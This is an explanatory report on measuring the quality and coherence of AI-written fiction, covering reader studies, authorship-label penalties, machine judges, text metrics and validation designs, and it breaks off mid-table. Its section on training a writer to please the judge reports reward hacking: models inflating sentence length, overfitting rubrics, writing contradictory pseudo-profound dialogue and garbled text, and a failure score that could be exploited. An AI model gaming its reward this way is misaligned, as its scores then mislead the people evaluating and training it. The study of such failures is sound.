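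Readers' ratings of different qualities can carry much of the same information. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had readers rate very short stories from 1 to 7 for creativity, enjoyment, originality and how likely they were to recommend them. Cronbach's alpha for the four ratings was 0.918, which implies an average correlation of about 0.74 between any two of them. Readers may have based all four ratings on one general impression.

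It probably helps to ask about something specific in the story. For example, an evaluator can ask readers to name a decision from which they learned something new about Mara and rate how convincing it was, instead of asking for a "character" score. The questionnaire should cover prose, character, originality, effect and enjoyment separately. Chakrabarty and colleagues also asked every reader to explain their answers in two or three sentences, with evidence from the text. The explanations helped them identify people who were choosing at random, and also record what readers thought they were judging.

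### Whether they know who wrote it

Readers' ratings can change when they believe a model wrote the text. *Bot or not* (Sears and Weisberg, 2026) separated the effect of the text from the effect of the label by giving some readers a false label. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes the study in *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. In it, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, with a label saying whether the author was a human or an AI.

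The ChatGPT stories got higher ratings, but readers also gave higher ratings to stories they believed humans had written. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) puts the AI stories' advantage at 6% for quality and the human label's advantage at about 3%. If those figures are right, labeling every story truthfully would cut the AI's lead roughly in half.

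Todasco and Cesare found no reliable effect of authorship labels on readers' ratings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two stories of about 200 words, and each reader saw one of them with a human author's name, Claude's name or no author. 254 readers remained after exclusions, mostly of people who couldn't remember the label correctly. Their average ratings across the four questions were 4.72 for the human label, 4.52 for the AI label and 4.37 for no label.

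These two results are compatible. In the smaller study, the difference in ratings between the human and AI labels was 0.20 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.24 to 0.64. A 3% effect on a rating of 4.7 is about 0.14 points, which is well inside that range. Todasco and Cesare say that their study was too small to detect small effects.

The largest body of evidence suggests that readers rate the same writing lower when they believe AI wrote it. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans first reported in *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023) that an AI label lowered ratings of emotional first-person poems but made no meaningful difference to ratings of short stories. They then found a penalty across 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, which Dolan (2026) describes in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. Changing the genre, the characters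 or the description of the AI did not reliably remove it.

In one of the experiments, with 3,590 participants, some readers were told to judge the text on objective qualities such as coherence and logic, but they still marked it down when they thought an AI had written it. Readers who rate the coherence of a novel labeled as AI-written may therefore give it a lower score than they would give the same text without the label.

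The penalty also varies between readers. In both Sears and Weisberg's study and Todasco and Cesare's, people with a positive view of AI judged stories with an AI label less harshly. A panel of AI enthusiasts and a panel of novelists could therefore disagree about a labeled book because of their views on AI rather than its text. Readers' assumptions about effort may be one reason for the penalty. Todasco and Cesare's readers typically guessed that a story took 148 minutes to write if it had a human name on it and six minutes if it had Claude's, and readers who guessed longer times tended to enjoy the story more.

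Readers should judge the text blind. Removing the author's name isn't enough, because the prose can reveal who wrote it. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, a detection program called Pangram identified 97% of the excerpts that models wrote from prompts alone as AI-written. The higher Pangram's confidence that an excerpt was AI-written, the less likely experts were to choose it. After the models were fine-tuned, Pangram identified only 3% of their excerpts, and most of this penalty disappeared.

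The experts may have recognised AI writing and marked it down, or they may have disliked the same features that the detector picks up, such as clichés. For the prompted models, the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between detection and preference, and three stylistic features together accounted for about 25%. Recognition could explain much of the rest. If it was the main cause, the 73% preference for human writing overstates how strongly the experts would have preferred it had they been unable to tell which texts were AI-written.

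General readers seem less able to recognise AI fiction. In two further experiments by Sears and Weisberg, 905 people read one story by a human and one by ChatGPT and tried to tell which was which. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. Experience with AI helped them tell the stories apart, but experience with fiction did not.

A paid online panel may be less blind than it looks, because readers at home can check a passage with a chatbot in seconds, even if they can't recognise AI prose themselves. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) shows that current models can identify AI prose about as well as specialist detectors when simply asked. Two of them also identified the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

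Evaluators can check whether the blinding worked by asking readers, after they have rated the stories, to guess which ones an AI wrote. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had readers rate all the stories first. Readers then saw the stories again and estimated how likely it was that an AI had written each one. The researchers revealed how the writer had used AI only after that. Asking for the guess first would have made readers look for signs of AI while they rated. Even in this order, the guesses are hard to interpret, because readers may decide that a human wrote a story simply because they liked it.

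### How to combine the answers

The simplest mistake is to pool the votes of expert and general readers. With the prompted models, each pair got three expert votes and 19 general ones. About 53% of the pooled votes went to the AI, which looks like a near tie and hides the experts' strong preference for human writing. The same problem affects the paper's finding that fine-tuned models beat the human writers on quality for 28 of the 30 authors. That count pools three expert votes per pair with 21 general votes, so it mainly reflects general readers' preferences.

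Majority voting also changes the numbers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), by the same team, counts each group's majority as a single verdict for 150 prompted pairs. Expert majorities preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs, compared with 73% of individual expert votes. The majority figure is higher because a two-to-one split counts as a full win. The 73% is the chance that one expert prefers the human excerpt, and the 82.7% is the chance that a panel of three does. A report should make clear which figure it gives.

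#### Noise or taste

Low agreement among general readers is harder to deal with. Chakrabarty and colleagues expected their low kappa and attribute it to the variety of people's tastes. They point out that general readers had a preference pattern of their own, which pure noise would not produce. But readers had to pick a winner even when they thought the excerpts equally good, and many may have chosen carelessly. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but reading two 450-word excerpts at a normal speed takes more than three and a half minutes, so someone who only skimmed could easily have stayed in.

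Kappa can't distinguish readers who choose at random from readers with consistent but opposing tastes. In one imaginary group, every reader chooses at random, with a 57% chance of picking the AI excerpt. In another, 57% of readers always prefer the AI's style and 43% always prefer the human's. In both groups, 57% of the votes go to the AI, two readers agree about 51% of the time, and kappa is zero.

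If both groups judged the same pairs twice, readers in the first would repeat their earlier choice only 51% of the time, while readers in the second would always repeat it. An evaluator can therefore tell these cases apart by showing some readers the same pair again a few weeks later, with the order reversed. The disagreement is largely noise if readers often contradict themselves, and largely taste if they are consistent but differ from one another. If it is largely taste, a single average would not describe any of the readers very well.

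The existing evidence suggests that readers disree for more than one reason. The general readers can't all have been choosing at random, because their preference for the AI rose from 57% to 70% when the AI's writing changed. Their agreement about style also rose, from a kappa of 0.10 to 0.26, when there was a bigger difference to see. Differences in taste must play some part too, since Marco and colleagues could predict individual readers' choices from the features each reader cared about. But we can't tell from this evidence how much of the disagreement each reason explains.

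#### How many readers and how many books

If disagreement is noise, averaging over more readers removes it. Treating kappa as roughly the correlation between two readers' judgments, the reliability of an average over $k$ readers is

$$R = \frac{k\,\kappa}{1 + (k-1)\,\kappa}$$

Reliability here is how closely a panel's average would correlate with that of a new panel of the same size. Three experts, with a kappa of 0.41, reach 0.68, and 19 general readers, with a kappa of 0.08, reach 0.62. To reach 0.8, an evaluator would need six experts or 46 general readers. Comparing two 100,000-word novels at the rates above would then cost about $10,000 with experts or $9,200 with general readers. These kappas come from short excerpts, and agreement about whole novels could be higher or lower.

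A larger panel of general readers measures their preferences more precisely, but it doesn't show what experts prefer. With the prompted models, the two groups had opposite preferences.

More readers also can't make up for too few texts. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how good a model's stories are on average. If $s$ stories differ in quality with a standard deviation of $\sigma_s$, and the ratings of $r$ readers differ with a standard deviation of $\sigma_r$, the standard error of the average is about

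$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{s} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{r}}$$

Sears and Weisberg's study would probably tell us more about AI fiction with extra stories than with extra readers. It had three AI stories and presumably about 840 readers for them. If the standard deviation is 1.4 points between readers on a seven-point scale, roughly as in Todasco and Cesare's study, and 0.5 points between stories, which is a guess, then the standard error of the mean rating is 0.29. Doubling the readers leaves it at 0.29, while doubling the stories lowers it to 0.21. The design is good for measuring the effect of a label on the same text, but three stories are weak evidence about AI fiction in general. Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, used even fewer AI stories, asking 20 people to compare two by ChatGPT-4o with one story by Alberto Moravia. They slightly preferred the AI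 stories, but might have preferred Moravia if they had read a different story of his.

An evaluator who wants to compare how well two models write novels will usually learn more from five novels per model with ten readers per novel than from one novel per model with fifty readers.

### What sales show

Sales are another possible measure of quality, and they appear to avoid these problems because buyers spend their own money and nobody has to write a questionnaire. The romance writer Coral Hart has published nearly 400 books since February 2025 using ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and defends their quality. She justifies the approach partly by saying that the "books are selling" (Wilkins, 2026, *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year*).

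This shows that at least some AI-written romance has buyers, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the books are good. People usually buy a novel before reading it, so a first sale depends on the cover, description, price and genre. Total sales also depend on the number of titles, since 370 books that sell 50 copies each reach 18,500, the same as one fairly successful novel. A sale to a reader who regrets the purchase counts as much as a sale to one who loves the book. Asano and Bastos mention a 2023 book about the Maui wildfires, written with AI and published within days of the disaster, that became an Amazon bestseller despite being poor and sensationalist.

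Hart also publishes under more than ten pen names. Buyers who don't know that a model wrote the prose can't hold it against the book, so these sales don't show that readers would accept openly AI-written romance. Readers might still buy it, however. *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories* reports an experiment in which people rated a story lower when they thought an AI had written it, but spent as much money and time on it as people who thought the author was human.

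Sales also don't measure how much people enjoy the fiction they generate for themselves, since none of it appears on a bestseller list. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found that users of language models generate a lot of this fiction.

What buyers do after the first purchase is more useful, if an evaluator can get the figures, because the share who finish a book and the share who buy the next in the series both depend on what is inside it. If 1,000 people buy the first of Mara's bakery romances and 600 of them buy the second, the first probably gave them something they wanted. The second figure still measures how much readers liked the book, and it favours books that end on a cliffhanger.

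## How to measure literary quality with machine judges

Comparing two novels with enough readers to get a reliable answer costs about $10,000, so many evaluators ask a language model to grade the writing instead. A machine judge always returns a score, but it is hard to find out whose opinion that score predicts, or whether it predicts anyone's.

### A rubric and a score out of ten

The simplest design gives a model the text and a list of criteria. *WritingBench* (2025) does this for six domains of writing, and fiction is only part of what it covers. The judge reads a request, a response and a criterion, then returns a score from 1 to 10 with a written justification. Because using a large model for every judgment is expensive, the researchers trained a dedicated critic model on 50,000 examples.

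ChatGPT-4o averaged 8.16, with scores between 8.1 and 8.4 in every domain. An 8.16 is hard to interpret because a model may not apply the scale the way an editor would. The justifications are still useful because a person can compare them with the text.

### Learning from readers' votes

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, trained judges on choices that people had already made. On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, users post stories in response to a prompt and vote for the ones they like. The researchers paired stories written for the same prompt and trained models to predict which had more votes. One type of judge gives each story a reward $r$, and the difference between two rewards gives the probability that readers prefer story A to story B:

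$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

Votes also depend on things other than the story. Earlier posts have more time to collect votes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later. Winners were also longer in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until length did not predict the winner. A small judge trained without the length correction strongly preferred the longer story.

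On 2,480 new pairs of stories from the forum, the best trained judges picked the winner 78% of the time. The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so 73% of the time, and small open models 56% to 60%. The trained judge did much worse on new stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. It ranked 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 people then compared the highest-ranked story with the lowest-ranked one. They chose the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked 41% of the time, which is a small margin between the best and worst of 64. Claude, however, did no better than chance.

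Fein and colleagues also read 50 of the forum pairs. Winning stories often had a twist or a good joke, and losing ones often felt dry. Some losing stories were incoherent, but this was not typical, so these votes provide little signal for training a judge to assess coherence.

### A percentile among human novels

Lin, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *WebNovelBench*, replace the score out of ten with a rank among human books. They collected 4,000 Chinese web novels, and DeepSeek-V3 graded extracts from them on eight dimensions, such as sensory detail and distinctive dialogue. A story's total is a weighted sum,

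$$s = \sum_{j=1}^{8} w_j z_j$$

where $z_j$ is how far the story is above or below the average human novel on dimension $j$, in standard deviations, and $w_j$ is the weight of that dimension. The percentile is the share of human novels with the same total or a lower one.

Nine of the 24 models tested scored above the 98th percentile, and the top one, Qwen3-235B, reached 99.9. GPT-4o scored 69. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the benchmark has almost no room left to show improvement.

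These results don't show that nine models write better than 98% of popular web novelists. Each model got a synopsis of the characters, plot and important scenes from a human novel, so it did not have to invent a story. Its prompt also listed the eight criteria, which the human novelists never saw. Most models wrote only 800 to 1,200 words at a time.

To check the judge, three people graded a sample of the output from 15 of the models. Their rankings closely matched the judge's, with an average correlation of 0.93. But this check compared the models only with one another, so it doesn't show that people would rank the models' writing above the human novels. Better evidence is that the judge placed 25 winners of the Mao Dun Prize, a major Chinese literary award, in the high range.

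The eight dimensions also overlap, with a single factor accounting for 75.6% of the variation in the scores. Lin and colleagues interpret this factor as overall narrative quality, but it could also be a halo effect, in which the judge's general impression of a story shapes all eight scores. Two of the dimensions, consistency of characterisation and coherence between scenes, together carry 26% of the weight. As with the Torrance checklist, a quality score meant to be separate from coherence should leave those two out.

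### Three ways for a machine to read a novel

None of these judges had to read a whole book. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (Yang and Jin, 2025) introduces LongStoryEval, a dataset for testing judges that do. It covers 600 novels published between 2024 and January 2025, averaging 121,000 tokens, with a maximum of 397,000. It includes each novel's average rating on Goodreads, a site where readers rate and review books, and about 340,000 reviews in total.

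They compared three ways of reading:

- **Chapter by chapter.** The judge grades each chapter with the help of a summary of the earlier ones, and the book's score is the average.
- **Running update.** The judge revises its review and scores after every chapter, and the last version counts.
- **Summary.** A model condenses the book into a plot summary, an analysis of the characters and a few excerpts, and the judge grades those.

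They also gave judges the full text in one pass, for books short enough to fit.

The measure of success is Kendall's rank correlation between the judge's scores and the Goodreads averages. For every pair of books, the judge either agrees with readers about which is better or disagrees. If $C$ pairs agree and $D$ disagree, then, ignoring ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

The share of pairs that the judge puts in the same order as readers is therefore $(1 + \tau)/2$. A judge that guesses has a correlation of 0 and gets half the pairs right.

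| Judge | How it reads | Correlation | Pairs in readers' order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One pass (shorter books only) | 0.055 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | Running update | 0.109 | 55% |
| GPT-4o | Summary | 0.134 | 57% |
| GPT-4o | Chapter by chapter | 0.152 | 58% |
| NovelCritique | Summary | 0.277 | 64% |

Given two of these novels chosen at random, GPT-4o will pick the one readers rated higher at most 58% of the time. Noisy ratings don't explain much of the error, because the books average more than 500 reviews each. With 150 test books, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.055, so the differences between the three ways of reading could easily be chance, and the one-pass result is indistinguishable from guessing.

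NovelCritique is a small model that Yang and Jin trained on 176,000 reviews of the other 450 books. People with moderate opinions are less likely to write reviews, so Yang and Jin chose reviews that matched each book's overall spread of ratings. They also adjusted for strict and generous reviewers. The model puts 64% of pairs of books in the right order, and probably does better when the two books have very different ratings.

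NovelCritique was trained to predict what readers thought of each book, so a higher correlation with Goodreads ratings makes it a better predictor of average liking, but not a better judge of coherence. It reads a summary instead of the whole novel, and a summary is unlikely to mention details such as how many loaves Mara's oven holds. The chapter-by-chapter judge has a similar problem because it sees earlier chapters only in summary. Both judges produce a plot score, but that score was checked only against Goodreads ratings.

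GPT-4o and the other judges in this test are 2024 models. Newer models handle long texts much better, as Wan and Chen's planted contradictions showed, so the one-pass result is probably the most out of date. But a model that is good at finding facts in a novel may still not predict well whether people will enjoy it.

A new test would need novels published after the judge's training data ends, because a model that has seen a book's reviews can repeat their verdict. *What is Good?* (2026), a study of how a model reasons about literary quality, also warns that recognising the source of a passage may influence the model's judgment.

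### What newer judges get wrong

Newer judges have mostly been tested on shorter texts, with discouraging results. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 human stories from r/WritingPrompts and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People and a machine judge rated the stories without knowing who wrote them. For originality, people gave the human stories an average of 3.13 out of 5 and the machine stories 3.18, which is no real difference. The machine judge gave the human stories an average of 4.68 and every machine story a 5.

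The judge was also poor at ranking the human stories against each other. Its scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The highest correlation was 0.31, for elaboration, which is closely related to length and detail. The judge's creativity scores followed its elaboration scores most closely, whereas people's creativity ratings were more closely tied to novelty, originality and surprise. So the judge may have been rewarding polish and detail. Tutone and colleagues used only one judge, an open model, so other judges may behave differently.

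Two stronger judges, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, showed a similar preference in *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta. They compared sections of published scientific papers with replacements written by the same two models. The judges preferred the machine's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and judge. With a rubric that GPT-5.6 had helped design, the machine's version won every time. The study did not test fiction, and the preference is a mistake only if the human sections were better. The researchers assumed they were because they had chosen high-quality papers.

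This may be a preference for machine prose in general, though people often describe it as judges favouring their own model family. The name on a text can also affect its score, and not always in the expected direction. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) changed the author label on identical documents. Google's judge scored texts 0.175 lower when they carried a rival's name, while Anthropic's scored them 0.279 higher. The documents were not stories either, but removing names from files is easy and avoids the problem.

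Machine judges also often score too generously. In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026) had three models grade long stories on the 14 Torrance questions, turned into scales from 1 to 10. One of them, Qwen3-80B, gave a 10 in 93% of its scores, which makes it useless for telling stories apart. Liu and colleagues dropped it, but the average of the other two had a reliability of only 0.206. The three experts in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study reached about 0.68 on short excerpts. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 0.206 also treats a difference in strictness between the judges as disagreement.

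Models' written reviews tend to be similarly generous. Readers gave the novel *Remedial Magic* an average of 2.9 out of 5. In Yang and Jin's test, Llama 3.1-8B gave the book's characters 4.0 and its plot 3.5, and wrote that the plot "could benefit from further refinement", a criticism that applies to nearly any novel. When Yang and Jin told models to list weaknesses as well as strengths, the reviews became too harsh. Scores for whole books also changed noticeably from run to run, even at settings meant to prevent this, so the researchers averaged five runs.

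Asking a judge to reason before it answers doesn't reliably help. In *LitBench*, doing so lowered the accuracy of one type of trained judge to 72%. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026), a study of creative tasks, found that several reasoning methods made judges favour longer answers even more.

Trusting judges because they agree with one another is also risky. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 ranked the 24 models in *WebNovelBench* almost identically, with a correlation of 0.986. *SAGE* (2026) reports agreement above 94% for its literary judge, which reviews its own assessment over several rounds. But *HoWToBench* (2026) compared five older judges and found that all five correlated well with one another, while two correlated very poorly with people.

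Before relying on a machine judge, an evaluator can have readers rate a few dozen of the texts and compare their ratings with the judge's, separately for human and machine writing. If the judge matches readers on the human stories but gives all the machine stories top marks, the evaluator can't use it to compare two models.

### Training a writer to please the judge

A judge's faults matter more when its score becomes a training target, because the model being trained learns to do whatever raises the score. Li, Jin and colleagues tried to solve this by improving the rubric before training. They had a model write its own versions of passages by expert human writers, working from the same context. Another model then revised the instructions for producing rubrics until the human passages scored higher. They then trained Qwen3.5-27B to write fiction that scores well on the new rubrics.

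For fiction, the writer model had to continue stories from public-domain books in the author's style. On a scale where the human original scores 10, training raised the model's score from 2.8 to 8.2, while Claude Opus 5 scored 6.8. In the researchers' own blind comparisons, the trained version won 19 times out of 20. The untrained version often used weak similes, such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloud".

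But the training also changed things that the rubric did not measure.

| | Human | Before training | Trained on the rubric | Rubric plus text features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Average sentence length doubled, to well above the human average. When the researchers also rewarded the writer for matching human sentence lengths and similar features, most of the distortion went away, but the rubric score was 8.2 both times.

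Their experiment with scientific papers shows the danger more clearly. After one round of training, the writer scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, higher than the human original. On a separate set of rubrics that it had not trained on, its score fell from 10.4 to 7.0. A second round of training, on both sets, fixed the problem.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system that adds a new penalty whenever it detects a model exploiting the reward. In creative writing, the first penalty was for dialogue that sounds profound although its lines contradict or merely repeat one another. Later penalties were for garbled fragments of text and for stories that run on through several epilogues. The contradictory dialogue shows how training a model to write what people seem to like can make its stories less coherent.

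Even how technical failures are scored can matter. *Writer-R1* (2026) gives the writer a reward between 0 and 1 for each text, and 0.4 if the scoring fails. In principle, a writer whose text would have scored 0.2 could get a higher reward by producing something that the judge can't process.

Criteria can also target known weaknesses. *POLARIS* (2026), which trains a small model to write long stories, uses a rubric that deducts points for clichés and predictable plots. An evaluator should not grade a model with the judge used to train it. It is better to use a different judge with a different rubric, and better still to use human readers.

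### Counting features of the text

A program can compute some measures directly from the text, without a judge. These measures give the same result every time, but most are weak indicators of quality. Tutone and colleagues compared seven such measures with readers' ratings of the same 200 stories.

The Creativity Index measures how much of a story's wording is not already on the web. For each length from 5 to 12 words, it finds the share of the story's words that are not part of any run of at least that length that also appears in a huge collection of web text, then adds the eight shares. Its correlation with readers' creativity ratings was 0.07. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the wording is to a language model, had weak negative correlations with almost all the ratings, so readers slightly preferred more predictable prose. The strongest positive correlation for any measure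 was 0.29, between repetitive sentence structure and ratings of elaboration.

A count of clichés per 1,000 words is easier to interpret, and clichés explained part of the experts' dislike of machine prose in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study. It is still only a rough guide, because a program that searches for "her heart skipped a beat" counts the phrase the same way whether it comes from a lazy narrator or from a character who talks in clichés for comic effect. Simple measures like this are most useful for comparing two versions of the same model. For example, a jump from 13 to 27 words per sentence is a good reason to read the output.

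Character is harder to count. *CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort protagonists by eight pairs of opposites from literary theory, such as complex or simple, and changing or static. It compared 200 human stories from Reddit with 4,400 stories by eight older and mostly small models. Most protagonists in both groups were complex and changed during the story. The clearest difference was that most machine stories settled everything about the protagonist by the end, while most human stories left something open. Larger models wrote much the same kinds of character as smaller ones.

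Tidy endings can count in favour of a story's coherence, because they resolve every plot thread, and against its quality if every story ends that way. However, the labels are not very reliable, since even experts agreed on them only moderately (kappa of 0.56), and Brei and colleagues say their classifier is worse than human annotators.

### Why originality takes more than one story

Suppose a model writes a story in which a baker finds a stranger's passport in the flour bin. A reader who sees only that story may find the idea original, even if the model repeats it in 30 stories out of 100. No measure based on that story's text alone can distinguish an original idea from a habitual one, because the text is the same either way.

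This may partly explain why the readers in Tutone and colleagues' study found the machine stories as original as the human ones. Someone who rates a few stories can't notice what a model does across hundreds. The Creativity Index does compare a story with other texts, but only word by word, so an old plot in fresh wording would score well.

To measure sameness, an evaluator can generate $n$ stories and average the similarity of every pair:

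$$\text{sameness} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{sim}(x_i, x_j)$$

The similarity score usually comes from a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers. The score reflects subject matter as well as plot, so two stories about bakeries will look alike even if one is a romance and the other a murder mystery. It therefore means little without a comparison, ideally with the same number of human stories written for the same prompts.

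Counting specific choices is cruder but easier to check. For each story, the evaluator records the protagonist's name, the job, the main twist and the type of ending. If 20 heroines out of 100 are called Mara and the other names are all different, the chance that two stories picked at random share a name is

$$\frac{20 \times 19}{100 \times 99} \approx 3.8\%$$

The same calculation works for twists and endings, where repetition does more harm than in names. For novels, it requires at least a few dozen books per model. Summaries are enough, since a repeated twist will show up in them, although a small continuity error such as a wrong number of loaves will not.

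## How to score coherence and quality on the same texts

An evaluator needs both a coherence score and a quality score for the same novel to tell whether it is coherent but dull, or loved but full of contradictions. Counting contradictions is slow, so an evaluator who already has a panel of readers may be tempted to ask them to rate the book's coherence from 1 to 5 as well.

### What a coherence rating measures

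Researchers often ask raters a question like this about generated stories. A much-cited collection of such ratings is HANNA, from *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022). According to the survey *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (2024), HANNA contains 19,008 ratings of 1,056 stories on a scale from 1 to 5, which works out to three ratings per story on each of six criteria: relevance to the prompt, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (2024) later used the same criteria to study language models as raters.

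HANNA defines coherence as "how much the story makes sense". A reader can rate this without comparing any two passages, and so can miss contradictions between them. For example, if the oven in Mara's bakery holds twelve loaves in chapter 2 and sixteen in chapter 30, each chapter still makes sense on its own.

A reader's coherence score may also depend on what they think of the book as a whole, so loving a novel may lead them to give it a 5 for coherence. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named this the halo effect in 1920, after noticing that army officers who rated a soldier highly on one quality tended to rate him highly on the others too.

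HANNA includes empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity to capture features that relevance and coherence leave out. Raters may still score these criteria similarly, so it is worth checking how closely the ratings correlate. A high correlation between coherence and engagement could be a halo effect or could be real, because a model that writes incoherent stories may also write boring ones.

Comparing readers helps to tell these apart. Suppose that reader $j$ rates story $i$ on criterion $c$, and that the rating is a sum of three parts:

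$$x_{ijc} = t_{ic} + h_{ij} + e_{ijc}$$

Here $t_{ic}$ is what readers in general see in the story on that criterion, $h_{ij}$ is this reader's personal impression of the story, which affects all six ratings equally, and $e_{ijc}$ is noise. The covariance between coherence and engagement is then

$$\text{same reader: } \operatorname{Cov}(t_{\text{coh}}, t_{\text{eng}}) + \operatorname{Var}(h) \qquad \text{different readers: } \operatorname{Cov}(t_{\text{coh}}, t_{\text{eng}})$$

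If readers' coherence ratings correlate 0.60 with their own engagement ratings but only 0.25 with other readers', the difference of 0.35 means that personal impressions account for about 35% of the variation in the ratings. Three ratings per story are enough for this comparison. Without this comparison, a figure like the average correlation of 0.74 between the four ratings in Todasco and Cesare's study is hard to interpret, because each reader supplied all four.

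This method detects only the part of the halo effect that differs between readers. If beautiful prose makes every reader think a book is more coherent, the effect shows up in both correlations and looks like a real property of the story. To detect that, the evaluator needs a measure of coherence that doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the book.

### Rating a whole book from five passages

Readers also can't judge the coherence of text they haven't read. For *MULTIGHOSTBENCH* (2026), Greco, Shetty and colleagues generated 928 books, averaging about 59,000 words each, to test software that identifies which model wrote a text. To check that the books were good enough for this, they had volunteers rate some of the novels by one model, Gemini Pro. Whole-book ratings averaged 4.16 out of 5 for coherence, 3.25 for engagement and 3.16 for surprise.

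These novels look coherent but rather dull, though the raters saw only five randomly chosen passages from each. Their definition of coherence included the consistency of events, characters and settings, and how the narrative progressed from beginning to end, so they had to guess at most of it.

Assuming each passage had 1,000 words, the raters saw about 8.5% of an average book. If the two halves of a contradiction were in unrelated places, the chance that both fell in the sample would be 0.085², or about 0.7%. In a book with 50 contradictions, the raters would see both halves of 0.36 contradictions on average, and about 70% of the time they wouldn't see both halves of any. Such a book could easily get the same score as a book without contradictions.

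The two people who rated each book didn't agree very well either, with agreement averaging only 0.214. Greco and colleagues add that 84.4% of the paired ratings were within one point of each other, but two people choosing at random between 3, 4 and 5 would be that close 78% of the time.

The gap between 4.16 and 3.25 shows that the raters used the scale differently for coherence and engagement, but not that they kept the two properties apart. If every rater had given every book exactly one point more for coherence than for engagement, the averages would differ by a similar amount, yet the two ratings would correlate perfectly. Because averages can't show whether readers can tell which books are more coherent, the evaluator has to compare scores book by book.

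### Two measures of each property

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a general test for this kind of problem in 1959. Evaluators measure each property in at least two ways, then compare the correlations among all the measures. Two measures of coherence should agree with each other more than either agrees with a measure of quality.

Suppose an evaluator has 20 generated novels of 100,000 words each. A checker searches every novel for contradictions, and a person confirms its reports. An editor who never sees the checker's list reads every novel with a ledger and counts the contradictions separately. Six expert readers rate the quality of the writing. A panel of general readers say how much they liked each book, as a rough second measure of quality. They also rate coherence from 1 to 5, and the evaluator wants to know whether that rating is useful.

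The table gives the correlations across the 20 novels. The two counts are reversed, so that a higher score is always better.

| | Checker's count | Editor's count | Experts' quality rating | Readers' liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor's count | 0.7 | | | |
| Experts' quality rating | 0.2 | 0.3 | | |
| Readers' liking | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | |
| Same readers' coherence rating | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

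The first four measures correlate as they should. The two counts correlate at 0.7 and the two measures of quality at 0.6, while correlations between a count and a measure of quality are all 0.3 or less. The readers' coherence rating correlates at 0.8 with how much the same readers liked the book but only 0.2 with the checker's count, so it mostly measures liking rather than coherence.

Before discarding the rating, the evaluator should consider more ordinary explanations for the 0.2, such as the small sample. With 20 novels, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.27 to 0.59 for a correlation of 0.2, and from 0.55 to 0.92 for a correlation of 0.8. With 100 novels, the interval around 0.2 would narrow to between 0.00 and 0.38. If the two true correlations were equal, a difference this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time, according to a test designed for correlations that share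 a measure.

Another is that the counts are noisy, since noise in either measure lowers a correlation. If the measures have reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$, the usual correction is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{R_1 R_2}}$$

With reliabilities of 0.7 for both the count and the rating, 0.2 becomes 0.29, which is still far below 0.8.

The last is that the novels may be too similar in coherence. If all 20 have between eight and ten contradictions per 10,000 words, nobody could rank them by impression, and even a good rating would correlate poorly with the count. The sample should include some novels with few contradictions and some with many. If the generated novels don't cover that range, the evaluator can add contradictions to some of them.

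Different people or tools need to provide the measures because a shared source can itself create correlations. If the editor also rated the prose, a halo effect could raise the correlation between the editor's count and quality. The same applies when one language model gives both scores.

### Results from human readers

No published study of generated novels seems to have used the full design, but a few have scored something close to both properties. The most useful of these with human readers is *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*. It used three methods to generate a story from each of five openings, giving 15 stories, each with 14 chapters and at least 40,000 words. The methods were NarraWorld, which is the paper's own memory system, StructMem, which is another memory system, and "full context", which gives the writing model the whole story so far. Two people with a background in narrative analysis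 read each complete story and rated it out of 100 without knowing which method had produced it.

| Method | Character | Plot | World and coherence | Style and creativity | Following the prompt | Overall |
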